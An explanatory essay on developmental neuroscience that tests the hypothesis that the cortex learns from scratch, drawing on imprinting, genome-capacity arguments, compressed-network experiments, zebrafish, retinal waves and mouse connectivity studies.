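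Further experiments showed that something about the fowl attracts chicks that have never seen one. The researchers presented pieces of the stuffed bird in various arrangements, and the results pointed to the head and neck. Later work narrowed this down to the natural arrangement of eyes and mouth. The preference is broad enough that chicks with no visual experience will also approach a stuffed duck or even a stuffed polecat, a predator. McCabe suggests that this does little harm where hens outnumber predators, because the preference only has to bring the chick close to an adult. Imprinting then bonds the chick to that particular bird.

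*Embryonic Exposure to Valproic Acid Impairs Social Predispositions of Newly-Hatched Chicks* reports the opposite pattern in chicks exposed in the egg to valproic acid, an epilepsy drug. They had weaker inborn social preferences but imprinted on artificial objects about as well as untreated chicks. Genes probably influence these inborn preferences. In *Newborn chicks show inherited variability in early social predispositions for hen-like stimuli*, chicks of three breeds all preferred a stuffed hen to a scrambled one during the first five minutes of testing, but their preferences then diverged by breed.

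It is less clear where the inborn detector is. *The Evolution of Social Orienting* notes that no forebrain lesion had yet affected the preference, which suggests a route through the older visual centres below the forebrain. But Kobylkov and Vallortigara (2024), in *Face detection mechanisms*, describe their own recordings from a higher forebrain area in chicks that had never seen a face. Neurons there responded strongly to a schematic face and much less to an inverted or asymmetric one. The signal appeared soon after the image did, so they think a lower area may detect the face and pass the result upward. If they are right, the recordings are compatible with a forebrain that learns from scratch. If the forebrain cells detect the face themselves, the forebrain has useful wiring before any relevant experience.

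### What the chick shows about Turner's argument

Turner responds to examples like this by arguing that imprinting relies on direct sensory cues, which genes could always access. This is true of the detector, but the chick ends up attached to one particular hen, whose appearance no gene could encode.

Byrnes has sketched how an innate detector could do this. Genes set aside one predictor, which he labels MOMMY, and fix where its output goes in the Steering Subsystem. During the critical period, the older visual system trains this predictor whenever it detects something vaguely mother-like, just as food in the mouth trains the predictor for salivation. Eventually the sight of that particular hen produces a high output, and the Steering Subsystem can then reward the chick for staying close to her. The genes don't have to specify which neurons represent the mother, because the predictor learns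 that and its output goes to a fixed place.

In a neural network model that McCabe describes, the recognition units fluctuate at random before training. The unit that happens to be most active when the chick first sees the object comes to respond to it, so chance determines which unit represents the mother. Every recognition unit has an adjustable link to the part that controls approach, so the behaviour works whichever unit that is. The model also has a direct path that bypasses recognition and allows for inborn preferences. McCabe notes that nobody has yet tested comprehensively whether the model matches the physiology.

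Byrnes based his sketch on geese and described it as plausible but unchecked. It is wrong for chicks in one detail, because it has the predictor permanently stop learning when the critical period ends. Chicks that have imprinted on one object can later imprint on a second and even a third, though their preference for the first tends to return. The sensitive period seems to end partly because the chick has formed an attachment and avoids unfamiliar things, while its capacity to learn continues.

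The inborn preferences also make learning more effective, since chicks imprint more strongly on objects they approach spontaneously. *Functional MRI of imprinting memory in awake newborn domestic chicks* lists several inborn attractions, including the colour red, movement that seems to start by itself, and face-like patterns. Researchers have linked the response to such movement with activity in the lateral septum, which Byrnes includes in the extended striatum and therefore expects to learn from scratch. This finding doesn't contradict him if the septum receives the signal from elsewhere, but he needs to explain it.

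### Innate fear or innate attention?

Fear of snakes is a common example of an innate human fear. One hypothesis is that genes build a detector for snake-like shapes and connect it directly to fear, much as a mouse's brainstem connects the sight of a bird overhead to running away. One of Turner's readers said that evolutionary psychologists used to favour this view but that recent research has moved towards another. On the newer account, the visual system gives priority to shapes that resemble snakes or spiders, but people have to learn the fear itself. Because they notice snakes more readily, they are more likely to associate them with a fright or with another person's alarm.

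If genes connect snakes directly to fear, a child should be afraid the first time they see one. If only attention is innate, the child should stare at the snake without fear but learn to fear it quickly after a bad experience. A child whose encounters were all pleasant might never become afraid. Finding that adults tend to fear snakes would not settle the matter, since both hypotheses predict it.

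Neither hypothesis conflicts with Turner's argument, because a long, curved shape is a sensory cue. Under the attention hypothesis, the brain could learn both the concept and the feeling, and genes might only need to make it more likely that the two become linked. Pope suggests that innate biases of attention may also play some part in sexual desire.

### Feelings about other people

Social feelings are harder to explain because there is often no shape or sound to detect. Byrnes imagines that an acquaintance, Rita, makes a remark about politics that implies she thinks he is stupid. He thinks the remark should trigger the innate drive to impress others. But he recognizes the insult only because he understands the language, the politics and Rita. He calls this the symbol grounding problem, and he still starts from it in *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2026), a preprint on the innate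 drives behind compassion, friendship and spite.

A possible solution uses predictors that have learned from a person's own experience. Suppose one has learned to predict when the person will cringe, such as just before a punch in the stomach. The thought "his stomach is getting punched" activates some of the same concepts in the cortex as "my stomach is getting punched", so watching someone else get punched produces a weaker version of the same signal. The Steering Subsystem receives this signal through a connection that genes specify, so it gets evidence of another person's feeling without having to search the cortex. Genes could then specify rules that use that evidence. A very simple rule for envy would make it unpleasant to detect happiness in someone else while feeling unhappy oneself.

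For this to work, the Steering Subsystem has to distinguish faint signals about someone else from faint signals about oneself, such as a memory of being punched. Byrnes suggests that innate detectors of human presence could help. They would help less if Rita sent her insult in a letter, because she would not be present. He says he is skipping several such difficulties, which he thinks researchers can solve.

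The proposal also depends on many innate teachers. In the Asterisk essay, a neuroscientist recalls proposing in 2016 that evolution had equipped the brain with many highly specific cost functions (rules that score how well a part of the brain is doing), which might train different areas of the cortex. These would give genes much more influence over feelings than a few crude rewards would, without any direct wiring to a learned concept.

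Byrnes accepts that an innate reaction to an abstract idea would cast doubt on the premise that the cortex learns from scratch, if no combination of sensory cues, bodily signals and learned predictors could have produced it. He doesn't think this is the case, but he admits it is possible. Turner's argument rules out a fixed connection to neurons whose role depends on experience, but not a rough innate detector that teaches the brain which of its own concepts to care about. There is good evidence that something close to this happens, at least in chicks.

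## How much of the brain's wiring can a genome specify?

Turner's argument is about whether genes can find one learned concept. A more general argument for learning from scratch compares the information in a genome with the information needed to describe a brain. Byrnes uses a version of it in *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 2. “Learning from scratch” in the brain*, where he finds it hard to imagine that a genome of less than a gigabyte specifies the exact connections of the 50 billion granule cells in the human cerebellum. The mismatch is even larger for the cortex, but what it implies depends on what genes would have to specify.

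### The counting argument

DNA has four chemical letters, so each base pair can hold two bits of information. The human genome has about 3.1 billion base pairs and can therefore hold at most 6.2 billion bits, or 775 megabytes. To encode each cortical connection individually, the genome would have to specify a target neuron for every synapse. Identifying one of the cortex's 16 billion neurons takes about 34 bits. If the cortex has 150 trillion synapses, which is a rough estimate, the full list would take up about 640 terabytes, some 800,000 times what the genome can hold, and it would not include the strength of any synapse.

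In *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024) use rounder numbers and find a gap of five to six orders of magnitude. They also give a lower estimate of 260 terabytes for the list, which would still be more than 300,000 times the size of the genome. All these comparisons understate the gap, because the same DNA also has to build the rest of the body.

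The gap depends heavily on the species. The roundworm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, and a complete table of which connects to which takes about 90,000 bits, while its genome can hold about 200 million bits. Mice have a genome almost as long as the human one but far fewer synapses. The mouse row below uses rough textbook figures of 14 million cortical neurons and 100 billion synapses.

| | Most the genome can hold | Neurons | Space for a list of all connections | List compared with genome |
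|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm, whole nervous system | 25 MB | 302 | 11 KB | About 2,000 times smaller |
| Mouse, cortex | 675 MB | 14 million | 300 GB | About 400 times larger |
| Human, cortex | 775 MB | 16 billion | 640 TB | About 800,000 times larger |

Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning*, points out that there is no evidence that the human brain uses any fundamental principle that a mouse brain lacks. If it uses none, a genome about as long as a mouse's builds a cortex with a thousand times as many neurons, presumably by applying the same rules to more cells.

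The counting argument shows that the genome cannot specify every synapse in the human cortex separately, and that we cannot inherit anything like an adult's store of knowledge. The genome could still specify useful wiring, because a short program can print a very long pattern. For example, a few lines of code can draw a chessboard of any size, although a list of every square's colour would grow with the board. The genome can produce only a tiny fraction of all possible wirings, and counting bits cannot show whether that fraction includes useful ones.

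### Wiring by rule

Shuvaev and colleagues give the example of a rule that tells each neuron to connect to its four nearest neighbours, which specifies a grid of unlimited size. Other rules depend on the molecules that cells carry on their surfaces. *Constructing graphs from genetic encodings* models nodes that connect if their identities are compatible. Simple rules of this kind reliably produced layered and hierarchical networks, and even rules chosen at random soon joined the nodes into a single network.

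Rules based on cell type would take up little of the genome. If the cortex had 1,000 types of neuron, a table of which type connects to which would have a million entries. At one byte per entry, that is about a megabyte, well under 1% of the genome. But the table can't specify which of the thousands of neurons of a given type a cell connects to, so that must depend on position, chance or activity. Type-based rules therefore lead naturally to the version of the hypothesis in which genes specify the large-scale wiring and leave local connections to chance.

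Finer neuron identities would let the genome control wiring more precisely. In principle, 34 marker molecules, each either present or absent, could give every neuron in the human cortex its own label. But the rules that use these labels would still have to fit in the genome.

Evidence from small nervous systems suggests that real genes work this way. Baruch, Itzkovitz and colleagues (2008), in *Using Expression Profiles of Caenorhabditis elegans Neurons To Identify Genes*, note that the worm's wiring is largely the same from one animal to the next. For many of its neurons, they could accurately predict which neighbours would become partners from the genes active in the cells. Qiao (2024), in *Deciphering the genetic code of neuronal type connectivity through bilinear modeling*, built a model that resembles an online recommendation system and applied it to the worm and the mouse retina. The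 model predicts whether two types of neuron connect by matching the genes active in each. Neither study involved the cortex, where researchers have to measure the wiring directly.

### Squeezing a skill through a small genome

A wiring rule can produce an orderly network that cannot perform any task. Shuvaev and colleagues note that repeated modules can explain simple feature detectors in the visual system but cannot directly encode a spider's ability to build a web. They therefore tested whether a network could keep a skill after its wiring was compressed.

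They used two artificial networks. The large one performs a task, and the small one, which stands in for the genome, generates the large one's weights. Given the labels of two neurons in the large network, the small one outputs the strength of the connection between them. The team trained the large network briefly, trained the small one to reproduce the resulting weights, rebuilt the large network from the small one's output, and repeated the cycle. They ran 500 cycles for the task of recognising handwritten digits. They then measured how well the rebuilt network performed before any further training.

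| Task | Weights in the large network | Compression | Performance before training | Performance of a fully trained network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 636,010 | 322-fold | 94% correct | 98% |
| Handwritten digits | 636,010 | 1,038-fold | 79% correct | 98% |
| Photographs in ten categories | 1.4 million | 92-fold | 76% correct | 89% |
| BeamRider, a video game | 3.3 million | Up to about 3,500-fold | Close to fully trained | – |
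| Making a simulated cheetah run | – | 4.9-fold | Close to fully trained | – |

An untrained network with random weights gets 10% of the images right. When the team shuffled the generated weights for the digits, performance fell to that level, so the skill depended on which connection had which strength. The small network that reached 94% has only 1,973 parameters, or about 8 kilobytes at the usual four bytes each. A human genome would have room for roughly 100,000 such networks, so a limited set of inborn detectors would fit easily.

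The compression is still far short of what a human cortex would need. Ratios in the hundreds or low thousands would be enough for the mouse figures above, but the human figures require a ratio of about 800,000. Shuvaev and colleagues expect their method to handle much larger networks, because the smallest possible "genome" grows only with the logarithm of the number of neurons. But that minimum is the size needed to tell the neurons apart, and a "genome" that small might not be able to encode a complicated skill.

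On the photographs, the compressed networks began at a higher level than networks that had started at random, but they learned no faster and improved along the same curve. Results on new tasks were mixed. Starting from weights for handwritten digits slightly slowed learning to recognise clothing, as though the network first had to unlearn the digits. Weights for the photographs helped with reading house numbers, but the benefit came from the early layers, which detect simple features, while the last two layers were a hindrance. If something similar holds for brains, evolution would have more reason to build in edge detectors than detectors for particular objects.

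Compressing the weights sometimes improved behavior. Simulated cheetahs with uncompressed networks often earned reward by tumbling or sliding on their backs, while those with compressed networks ran normally. The compressed networks also adapted faster after gravity increased by 50%.

The procedure differs from evolution because it copies what the large network has learned back into the "genome", whereas animals do not pass on what they learn through their genes. Shuvaev and colleagues acknowledge this and argue that natural selection could reach a similar result more slowly. Within several dozen generations of a simple model in which survival depends on performance, animals born competent replaced those that had to learn everything. The researchers concede that the model doesn't explain why mammals are helpless for so long.

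In the comments on Byrnes's post, Jan asked why evolution would not give the cortex a head start on edges, which have been part of the visual world for as long as there have been eyes. Byrnes answered that random local wiring would make that impossible, but this depends on how random the wiring is. Zador allows that learning can still be the better strategy, because an animal that learns may end up more competent, especially where conditions change within a lifetime. A fruit-eater could inherit a tendency to look for trees but would have to learn where the local groves are.

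### Zebrafish raised without neural activity

*Functional neuronal circuits emerge in the absence of developmental activity* (Barabási, Schuhknecht and Engert, 2024) tested whether a real brain can become useful without any activity to learn from. It studied the optomotor response, in which a young zebrafish turns and swims along with the movement of the scene around it. In a stream, this keeps the fish in place. The fish has to detect the direction of motion and build up evidence over several seconds before turning.

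Researchers projected moving stripes beneath freely swimming fish six days after fertilisation and counted how often the fish turned in the right direction. Normally reared fish did so 96.7% of the time. Fish reared in complete darkness did so 94.9% of the time, and 94% of the time on their first trial. Rearing fish under a flashing light had a similarly small effect.

Zebrafish raised in darkness still have spontaneous brain activity, which begins at two to three days. To stop it, the team kept other fish in tricaine, an anaesthetic that blocks the sodium channels neurons need to fire, from 36 hours until the test on day six. They discarded every dish in which any fish responded to light or touch. Recordings from individual neurons confirmed that long treatment eliminated spontaneous firing.

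After the researchers washed out the drug, the fish could swim and responded to the stripes, but only 55% of their turns were correct in the first hour, compared with 50% for guessing. Accuracy rose to 75% after two hours, 89% after six and 93% after 24. The fish recovered in darkness, but the brain could still have been learning from its own activity.

To check, the team recorded brain activity as the drug wore off. Neurons preferred one direction of movement as soon as they responded to movement at all, whereas a circuit that needed practice would respond to all directions at first and gradually become selective. The neurons also took as long to build up evidence as those of fish anaesthetised for only an hour. The fish therefore seem to have recovered because the drug cleared. The recordings came from only three fish per condition, and those fish saw moving stripes during the recovery,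 so very rapid learning remains possible but seems unlikely.

The treatment also harmed the fish, which had hunched backs and uninflated swim bladders and never swam more than half as often as normal ones. The team acknowledges that the circuits that set the rhythm of swimming may need activity to mature. Tricaine also left some signalling between cells intact, including calcium signals and spontaneous neurotransmitter release, and the team thinks this signalling is probably essential for building circuits.

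Blocking neural activity throughout development is the right kind of test for the claim that a brain part produces nothing useful before it has been active. But the recordings were from the tectum, the pretectum and the hindbrain, none of which Byrnes expects to learn from scratch. The tectum's mammalian counterpart, the superior colliculus, is in the brainstem. The result is what his hypothesis predicts for those areas, and it leaves open whether a mammal's cortex could also develop working circuits without activity. It does show that genes can build a circuit that weighs evidence without help from neural firing, so the genome's small size, which the counting argument relies on, is no reason on its own to think the cortex must learn everything.

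Marachlian, Avitan and colleagues (2018) report in *Principles of Functional Circuit Connectivity* that the basic pattern of connections in the fish tectum forms even without input from the eyes, but that visual experience affects its fine structure.

Barabási told Dolan (2024), in *Harvard scientists just revealed a remarkable fact about brain development*, that his calculations showed development contains enough information to specify every connection and its strength, "even in the human brain". This can be true only if the wiring follows a highly compressible pattern. Development can expand the genome's instructions into wiring, but any further useful detail must come from outside the organism. Random variation in growth would make brains differ without making them more competent. The published paper is much more cautious and proposes hard wiring mainly for reflexes and adaptive movements.

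### Evolving the ability to learn

Genes might also prepare the cortex to learn quickly without making it competent at first. Midler and Vazquez simulated this in *Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics* (2026). They briefly trained each network in a population, then scored it. The highest-scoring networks had offspring, which inherited their parents' weights from before training, with small random changes. Selection therefore favoured networks that could learn, but nothing they learned was passed on.

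Before training, the evolved networks balanced a pole for about 5 time steps, compared with 7 for an untrained network and 1,000 for networks that had learned the task in the ordinary way. On another task, which involved learning facts such as that a canary can fly, a network with no evolutionary history needed 1,597 rounds of training, while one evolved for 4,000 generations needed 148. Shuvaev and colleagues found the opposite pattern, in which networks started out skilled but learned at the usual speed.

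The journal eLife published the work with reviews in August 2026 and judged the question useful but the evidence incomplete. One reviewer found it implausible that evolution could pass on a full set of weights, which is the counting argument again, and asked for a comparison with networks that simply alternated brief training with random changes, to see how much selection contributed. The other reviewer considered the algorithm a rediscovery of existing methods and suspected that the results depended heavily on the settings. They suggested that evolution might only have pushed the network's responses to different items further apart, which would make any later learning easier.

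Even so, the simulation reveals a gap in the definition of learning from scratch. A network can begin with useless output, as Byrnes requires, while its starting weights already contain information from evolution that speeds up learning. A cortex like this would fall between the built-in biases he allows and the evolutionary pretraining he rejects, and tests of newborns' abilities would not detect it. The simulation does not show that such a cortex is possible, because each network inherited every weight directly, without having to fit them into a genome.

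## Is the first wiring of the cortex random?

The genome cannot list every synapse in a human cortex, but it could still control the wiring down to a fairly small scale. In *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 2. “Learning from scratch” in the brain*, Byrnes puts the limit at clusters of a few dozen granule cells. These tiny neurons fill layer 4, where most signals from the senses arrive, in many areas of the neocortex. He argues that nearby inputs are distributed randomly among the cells within a cluster. Researchers can check how far down genetic control extends by measuring the wiring before an animal has had any experience.

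### Pathways, layers and cell types

Sensory signals reach the neocortex through the thalamus and enter mainly at layer 4. Neurons there send signals up to layers 2 and 3, which researchers usually treat as one layer (2/3), and those neurons send signals down to layers 5 and 6. The layers form in the embryo. In mice, dividing cells called radial glia produce the excitatory neurons between about the tenth and seventeenth days after conception. The earliest neurons settle in the deepest layers, and later ones migrate past them towards the surface. Inhibitory neurons, which make other neurons less likely to fire, form elsewhere and migrate in sideways. In *Cell type composition and circuit organization of clonally related excitatory neurons*, Cadwell, Scala and colleagues (2020) predicted a young mouse neuron's layer from its active genes with about 80% accuracy.

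Neurons don't seem to need to exchange chemical signals to build this framework. Verhage and colleagues (2000) bred mice that lacked a protein neurons need to release neurotransmitter. The animals still developed normal layers, fibre pathways and structures that looked like synapses, but their neurons then began to die, and the mice did not survive birth. Sando and colleagues (2017) stopped almost all release of glutamate, the main excitatory neurotransmitter, from certain neurons in the mouse hippocampus. Some of these neurons grew smaller branches or made fewer contacts, but they largely kept their usual pattern of connections, and their synapses had a normal shape.

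These experiments reveal much less about the fine wiring. Verhage's mice died at an age when excitatory neurons in the cortex have barely begun to connect with one another. In both cases, researchers could see that synapses had formed but could not test whether the network would have done anything useful. Stopping neurotransmitter release also does not stop all communication, because many young neurons pass electric current directly to one another through channels called gap junctions.

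Genes also seem to influence which types of neuron connect. Some neurons in layer 6 send signals both back to the thalamus and to other cortical neurons. In adults, they connect preferentially to one fairly rare type of inhibitory neuron. *Cell-type-selective synaptogenesis during the development of excitatory connectivity in the mammalian neocortex* (2025) found that they favour this type from the start, rather than connecting to everything nearby and then losing most of the connections. It also looked for "silent" synapses, which exist but do not yet pass a normal signal, and found none. Making the layer 6 neurons harder to excite caused their fibres to grow more within layer 6 but did not change their later branching in layer 4.

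So the first wiring isn't random with respect to cell type, though Byrnes's claim allows for rules of that kind.

### Edge detectors before sight

Many neurons in the primary visual cortex, the first cortical area to receive signals from the eyes, fire most strongly in response to an edge at a particular angle, a property called orientation tuning. In cats, neurons in a column through the cortical layers prefer similar angles, and *Interneuron and glial mechanisms underlying V1 orientation map dynamics*, a 2026 review, describes how the preferred angle changes smoothly across the surface to form pinwheel-like patterns. In mice, neighbouring neurons often prefer quite different angles.

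Ferrets are useful for studying how the tuning develops because their eyes open about a month after birth. *The Ferret as a Model System for Neocortex Development and Evolution* reports that their visual neurons already have orientation tuning when the eyes open. *A model for the origin and development of visual orientation selectivity* describes earlier recordings in which each ferret's map kept the same layout for many weeks, even though the first responses were weak. It also cites work that found orientation maps in cats that had never seen anything with either eye.

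Mouse neurons are also tuned when the eyes open, at about two weeks. *Rapid development of motion-streak coding in the mouse visual cortex* found this in the primary visual cortex and in the areas that receive its output. The researchers could not completely rule out brief exposure to light in the home cage, but they cite evidence that short exposure makes little difference.

Tuning is incomplete at this age. *Development of visual response selectivity in cortical GABAergic interneurons* found that before ferrets can see, their excitatory neurons prefer particular angles, but their inhibitory neurons respond erratically. Bursts of activity recruit all the inhibitory neurons, whatever the angle of the stimulus. A week of normal vision gave the inhibitory neurons strong tuning, and they could still acquire it if vision began late.

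These findings show that the visual cortex produces more than noise before the eyes open. It may still have learned something by then, because the neurons have already been active for some time.

### Retinal waves

The retinal waves that Byrnes suggests as training data are bursts of firing that spread across the retina before it can respond usefully to the outside world.

Retinal waves could produce an edge detector through a simple learning rule, in which a synapse strengthens when the neurons on both sides are active together. The retinal cells along the front of a wave fire at about the same time, and the front is roughly a line. If a cortical neuron happens to fire when a front at a particular angle passes, its connections from the cells along that line become stronger, so it responds more readily to the next front at that angle. After many waves, it prefers that angle, and later it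 responds to real edges at that angle too. *A model for the origin and development of visual orientation selectivity* simulates learning of this kind and proposes that the orientation map gets its stable layout from the arrangement of cells in the retina.

Byrnes asked Jan whether cortical neurons would still have orientation tuning without the waves. Jan answered that blocking the waves disrupts the cortex about as badly as being born without eyes. Jan also described mice that lack beta-2, one part of a receptor for the neurotransmitter acetylcholine. These mice still have waves, but the firing is less closely coordinated across space and time. They fail to follow moving stripes with their eyes, and their cortical neurons respond abnormally to patterns of light.

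This evidence fits Byrnes's view better than Jan's. The results suggest that the pattern of the waves matters, as it would if the cortex were learning from it. If neurons needed only some activity to stay healthy, weaker coordination should do little harm as long as the waves continued. The evidence is not conclusive, because neurons elsewhere in the brain also use the beta-2 receptor, so the mutation could affect vision in other ways.

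Waves in each eye don't fully explain the first wiring either. Many neurons in the visual cortex receive input from both eyes and prefer the same angle through each. *A model for the development of binocular congruence in primary visual cortex* notes that the waves in one eye are largely independent of those in the other, yet in cats the two eyes' maps match well soon after the eyes open. Something else must help to align them, which could be brief visual experience, activity that reaches the cortex from both eyes' pathways at once, or inherited wiring. The study of motion streaks in mice concludes that how orientation tuning arises without visual experience is still largely unknown, and it does not rule out either genetic wiring or spontaneous activity.

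### Does practice on self-generated signals count as learning?

Learning from waves satisfies Byrnes's definition, because the cortex would improve by processing signals, even though those signals came from inside the animal.

However, this weakens the hypothesis, because genes help build the retina and so influence the patterns it produces. If those patterns resemble the edges and movements of the visible world, evolution has passed on information about that world without setting the strength of any cortical synapse. Training data can therefore carry inborn information, just as the learning rule, the architecture and the starting weights can. One commenter on Byrnes's post made the related suggestion that waves in the cortex and the retina prepare the brain to expect causes to act mostly on things nearby in space and time.

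Arguments about values depend partly on what a developing brain could plausibly teach itself through spontaneous activity. A retina can easily produce a moving line, because a wave of firing already has that form. It's much harder to see how an embryo could generate activity resembling a friendship or an act of cheating, since no simple pattern of firing corresponds to either. Spontaneous activity could therefore give the cortex a head start on simple sensory features, which Turner's argument already allows genes to detect, without giving it abstract concepts.

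### Which neighbours connect?

In the adult mouse visual cortex, neurons that respond to similar things are more likely to connect to each other. Ko and colleagues (2013), in *The emergence of functional microcircuits in visual cortex*, investigated when this pattern appears. They showed images to a living mouse and recorded how individual layer 2/3 neurons responded, using a dye that glows when a cell is active. They then removed the brain, found the same cells in a thin slice, and made each cell fire while recording from the others to see which were connected.

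Ko, Mrsic-Flogel and Hofer (2014), in *Emergence of feature-specific connectivity in cortical microcircuits*, repeated the measurements in mice kept in complete darkness from just before the age when mice open their eyes. The table compares these mice with normally reared ones. Selectivity is 0 for a neuron that responds equally to its preferred angle and the perpendicular angle, and 1 for a neuron that responds only to its preferred angle.

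| | Normal mice, eyes just open (13–14 days) | Normal mice, 22–26 days | Mice reared in darkness, 22–26 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons with reliable tuning to moving stripes | 32% | 55% | 50% |
| Average selectivity of responsive neurons | 0.61 | 0.66 | 0.68 |
| Connections found, out of those tested | 58 of 353 | 64 of 295 | 44 of 233 |
| Neurons with similar preferred angles connect more often | No | Yes | Yes |
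| Unresponsive neurons connect with each other less often than responsive ones do | No | Yes, over four times less often | No |

When the eyes opened, layer 2/3 neurons already had orientation tuning, but the angles they preferred did not predict which neighbours they connected to. This is the clearest support for local randomness in the developing cortex, at least with respect to preferred angle.

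Over the next week or so the connections became organised, even in darkness. In the mice reared without light, neurons with similar preferences were more than twice as likely to connect as neurons with preferences at right angles. Vision did contribute, though. Similarity in neurons' responses to films of natural scenes predicted connections less strongly in the dark-reared mice than in normal ones, and only normal mice lost most of the connections between unresponsive neurons. The dark-reared group had six animals, so the size of the difference between the groups is uncertain.

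Ko and colleagues suggest that spontaneous activity organises much of the early wiring, since retinal neurons continue to fire in the dark. Two cortical neurons that receive input from the same retinal cells would often fire together, which would strengthen the connections between them. They also allow for other mechanisms inside the brain. Their experiment excluded visual experience but not spontaneous activity, so it cannot distinguish the effect of spontaneous activity from that of the other mechanisms.

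The neurons had tuning before they had organised connections with one another, so the tuning presumably came from signals arriving through the thalamus and layer 4. *Processing of Feature Selectivity in Cortical Networks with Specific Connectivity* (Sadeh, Clopath and Rotter, 2015) describes a computer model in which the later connections between like-tuned neurons amplified existing tuning and let the network complete a pattern when only part of it was active.

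Gu and Cang (2016), in *Binocular matching of thalamocortical and intracortical circuits in the mouse visual cortex*, used light to control cortical activity so they could measure how much of a layer 4 neuron's input came from the thalamus and how much from other cortical neurons. In adults, input from both sources was strongest for the same angle through either eye. In young mice, the thalamic input already matched slightly between the eyes, but random connections within the cortex hid the match. Gu and Cang propose that the thalamic input then guides the cortical connections into place.

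This result only partly supports Byrnes. He argues that the random mixing happens when layer 4 cells receive their inputs, but the inputs from the thalamus were already slightly organised, and the random connections were those within the cortex.

### Sister neurons

Some connections depend on which mother cell the neurons came from. In *Specific synapses develop preferentially among sister excitatory neurons in the neocortex* (2009), Yu, Bultje and colleagues injected mouse embryos with a virus that made a few dividing cells, and all the neurons those cells produced, glow green. Neurons from the same mother cell usually settle roughly above one another in different layers. After birth, they recorded from pairs of these sister neurons and from unrelated neurons beside them.

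Of 179 pairs of sister neurons, 65 were connected by a synapse, compared with 9 of 143 pairs made up of a sister and an unrelated neighbour. The connections mostly ran in the same directions as in the adult cortex. Among sisters in layers 4 and 2/3, for example, 15 of 19 connected pairs had a synapse running from layer 4 up to layer 2/3. Sisters were more likely to be connected even where the branches of related and unrelated neurons overlapped almost completely, so distance can't explain the preference.

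The team found synapses in none of 34 sister pairs in the first five days after birth, in 2 of 21 pairs at six to nine days, and in 7 of 20 pairs at 10 to 13 days. By then the retina has been producing waves for some time, so the pattern could depend partly on activity. Sister neurons also exchange current through gap junctions before they form chemical synapses, and Yu, He and colleagues found that this early coupling influences the later wiring (*Preferential electrical coupling regulates neocortical lineage-dependent microcircuit assembly*).

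Genes also contribute. *TBR2 coordinates neurogenesis expansion and precise microcircuit organization via Protocadherin 19* reports that removing the gene Tbr2 disrupts the preference for sisters. The review *Mechanisms Underlying Target Selectivity for Cell Types and Subcellular Domains* reports that the preference also depends on neurons migrating normally and on protocadherins, a family of cell-surface proteins that may help cells recognise one another.

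Cadwell and colleagues found that the rule is narrower than many researchers had assumed. They labelled larger families, with a median of 60 neurons descended from an average of two radial glia. Related neurons were more likely than unrelated ones to connect across layers, but no more likely to connect within a layer. This is consistent with the results of Yu and colleagues, who tested only pairs in different layers. The evidence for layer 4 is mixed, because *Establishment of high reciprocal connectivity between clonal cortical neurons* found that related neurons there often connect in both directions.

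In the comments on Byrnes's post, Jan cited work on related neurons as a reason to doubt that the brain's starting weights are random. That work does count against a strict version of local randomness, because two neighbours with equal access to a fibre have different chances of connecting to it. But a preference for connecting to sister neurons carries little information about the world, even though it gives the wiring a clear pattern.

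The review notes that related neurons tend to prefer similar edges. This could be because they share inputs, which would drive them together when waves pass. For inherited wiring to supply useful content, genes would have to influence what a family of neurons responds to, not just which neurons belong to it. The recordings of sister pairs did not test whether genes do this.

### What an adult wiring map can show

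The most detailed maps of cortical wiring come from MICrONS, a large American project on the mouse visual cortex. In 2025 it published measurements from about a cubic millimetre of one adult mouse's brain, in papers including Bae, Baptiste and colleagues (2025), *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex*. The researchers recorded the responses of roughly 75,000 neurons while the mouse watched films, then cut the tissue into extremely thin slices, photographed them with electron microscopes and used software to trace the cells and their synapses.

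Ding and colleagues (2025) analysed the same data and found that neurons with similar responses connect preferentially to each other, both within and between layers and visual areas. The preference remained after they accounted for how close the cells' branches came to one another. It depended on the features a neuron responds to, such as the angle of an edge, and not on where in the scene those features have to appear.

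A map of an adult brain cannot show how this rule arose. In the dark-rearing experiments, similarly tuned neurons were preferentially connected at about three and a half weeks in both normally reared and dark-reared mice. Normally reared mice had no such preference when their eyes opened. Someone who examined only the older animals could reasonably conclude that genes had specified the rule, that spontaneous activity had produced it, or that the mice had learned it from visual experience.

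Ding and colleagues also trained artificial networks on a simple classification task and found that the networks developed similar wiring patterns. So learning can produce the rule, but this doesn't show that the brain acquires it this way. A stronger test would map the wiring of several animals at different ages, or compare normal animals with ones whose early activity researchers had altered.

### A hippocampus that starts out crowded

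The hippocampus, part of the cortex in Byrnes's sense, has a region called CA3 whose neurons connect extensively with one another. Researchers think these connections let the brain recall a whole memory from part of it. Vargas Barroso, Watson and colleagues in Peter Jonas's group at the Institute of Science and Technology Austria mapped these connections in mice soon after birth, in juveniles and in adults (*Developmental emergence of sparse and structured synaptic connectivity*, 2026).

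The adult connections were sparse and structured. According to Particle.news' *Study Maps How Mouse Memory Circuit Prunes From Dense to Structured*, a short summary of the paper, the newborn network was dense and looked random. Individual connections were also stronger at first. One input could make a young neuron fire, whereas an adult neuron needed several at once. The group's computer models suggest that these changes improve some aspects of storing and retrieving memories.

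The result reported in Live Science's *The brain's memory center doesn't start as a blank slate, study suggests* doesn't necessarily count against Byrnes, because "blank slate" has a different meaning here. In ISTA's *Do memories form on a blank slate*, it refers to a network that starts with no connections. Jonas argues that neurons in such a network would be too far apart to find one another, and that starting with a dense network and selectively pruning it would make it easier to link sights, sounds and smells. An artificial network with random weights isn't blank in this sense either, because it usually has every possible connection between one layer and the next before training.

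Jonas told Live Science that connections formed before birth are more likely to be a by-product of development than true memories. Dense, apparently random wiring without stored content is close to what Byrnes expects. The CA3 maps don't establish that the later structure comes from learning, though, because the team compared animals of different ages without controlling their experiences.

### Firing sequences before experience

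Other researchers have looked for order in neural activity. Neurons in the hippocampus fire in particular sequences when a rat runs along a path. The news article *Humans born with preconfigured brains* describes older studies of "preplay", in which the cells fired in a path's sequence before the rat had walked it. Such results suggest that the brain already has a stock of sequences and later attaches some of them to places. But a rat that has explored other places may have learned its sequences there, so preplay in an experienced animal cannot show what the hippocampus contains before any experience.

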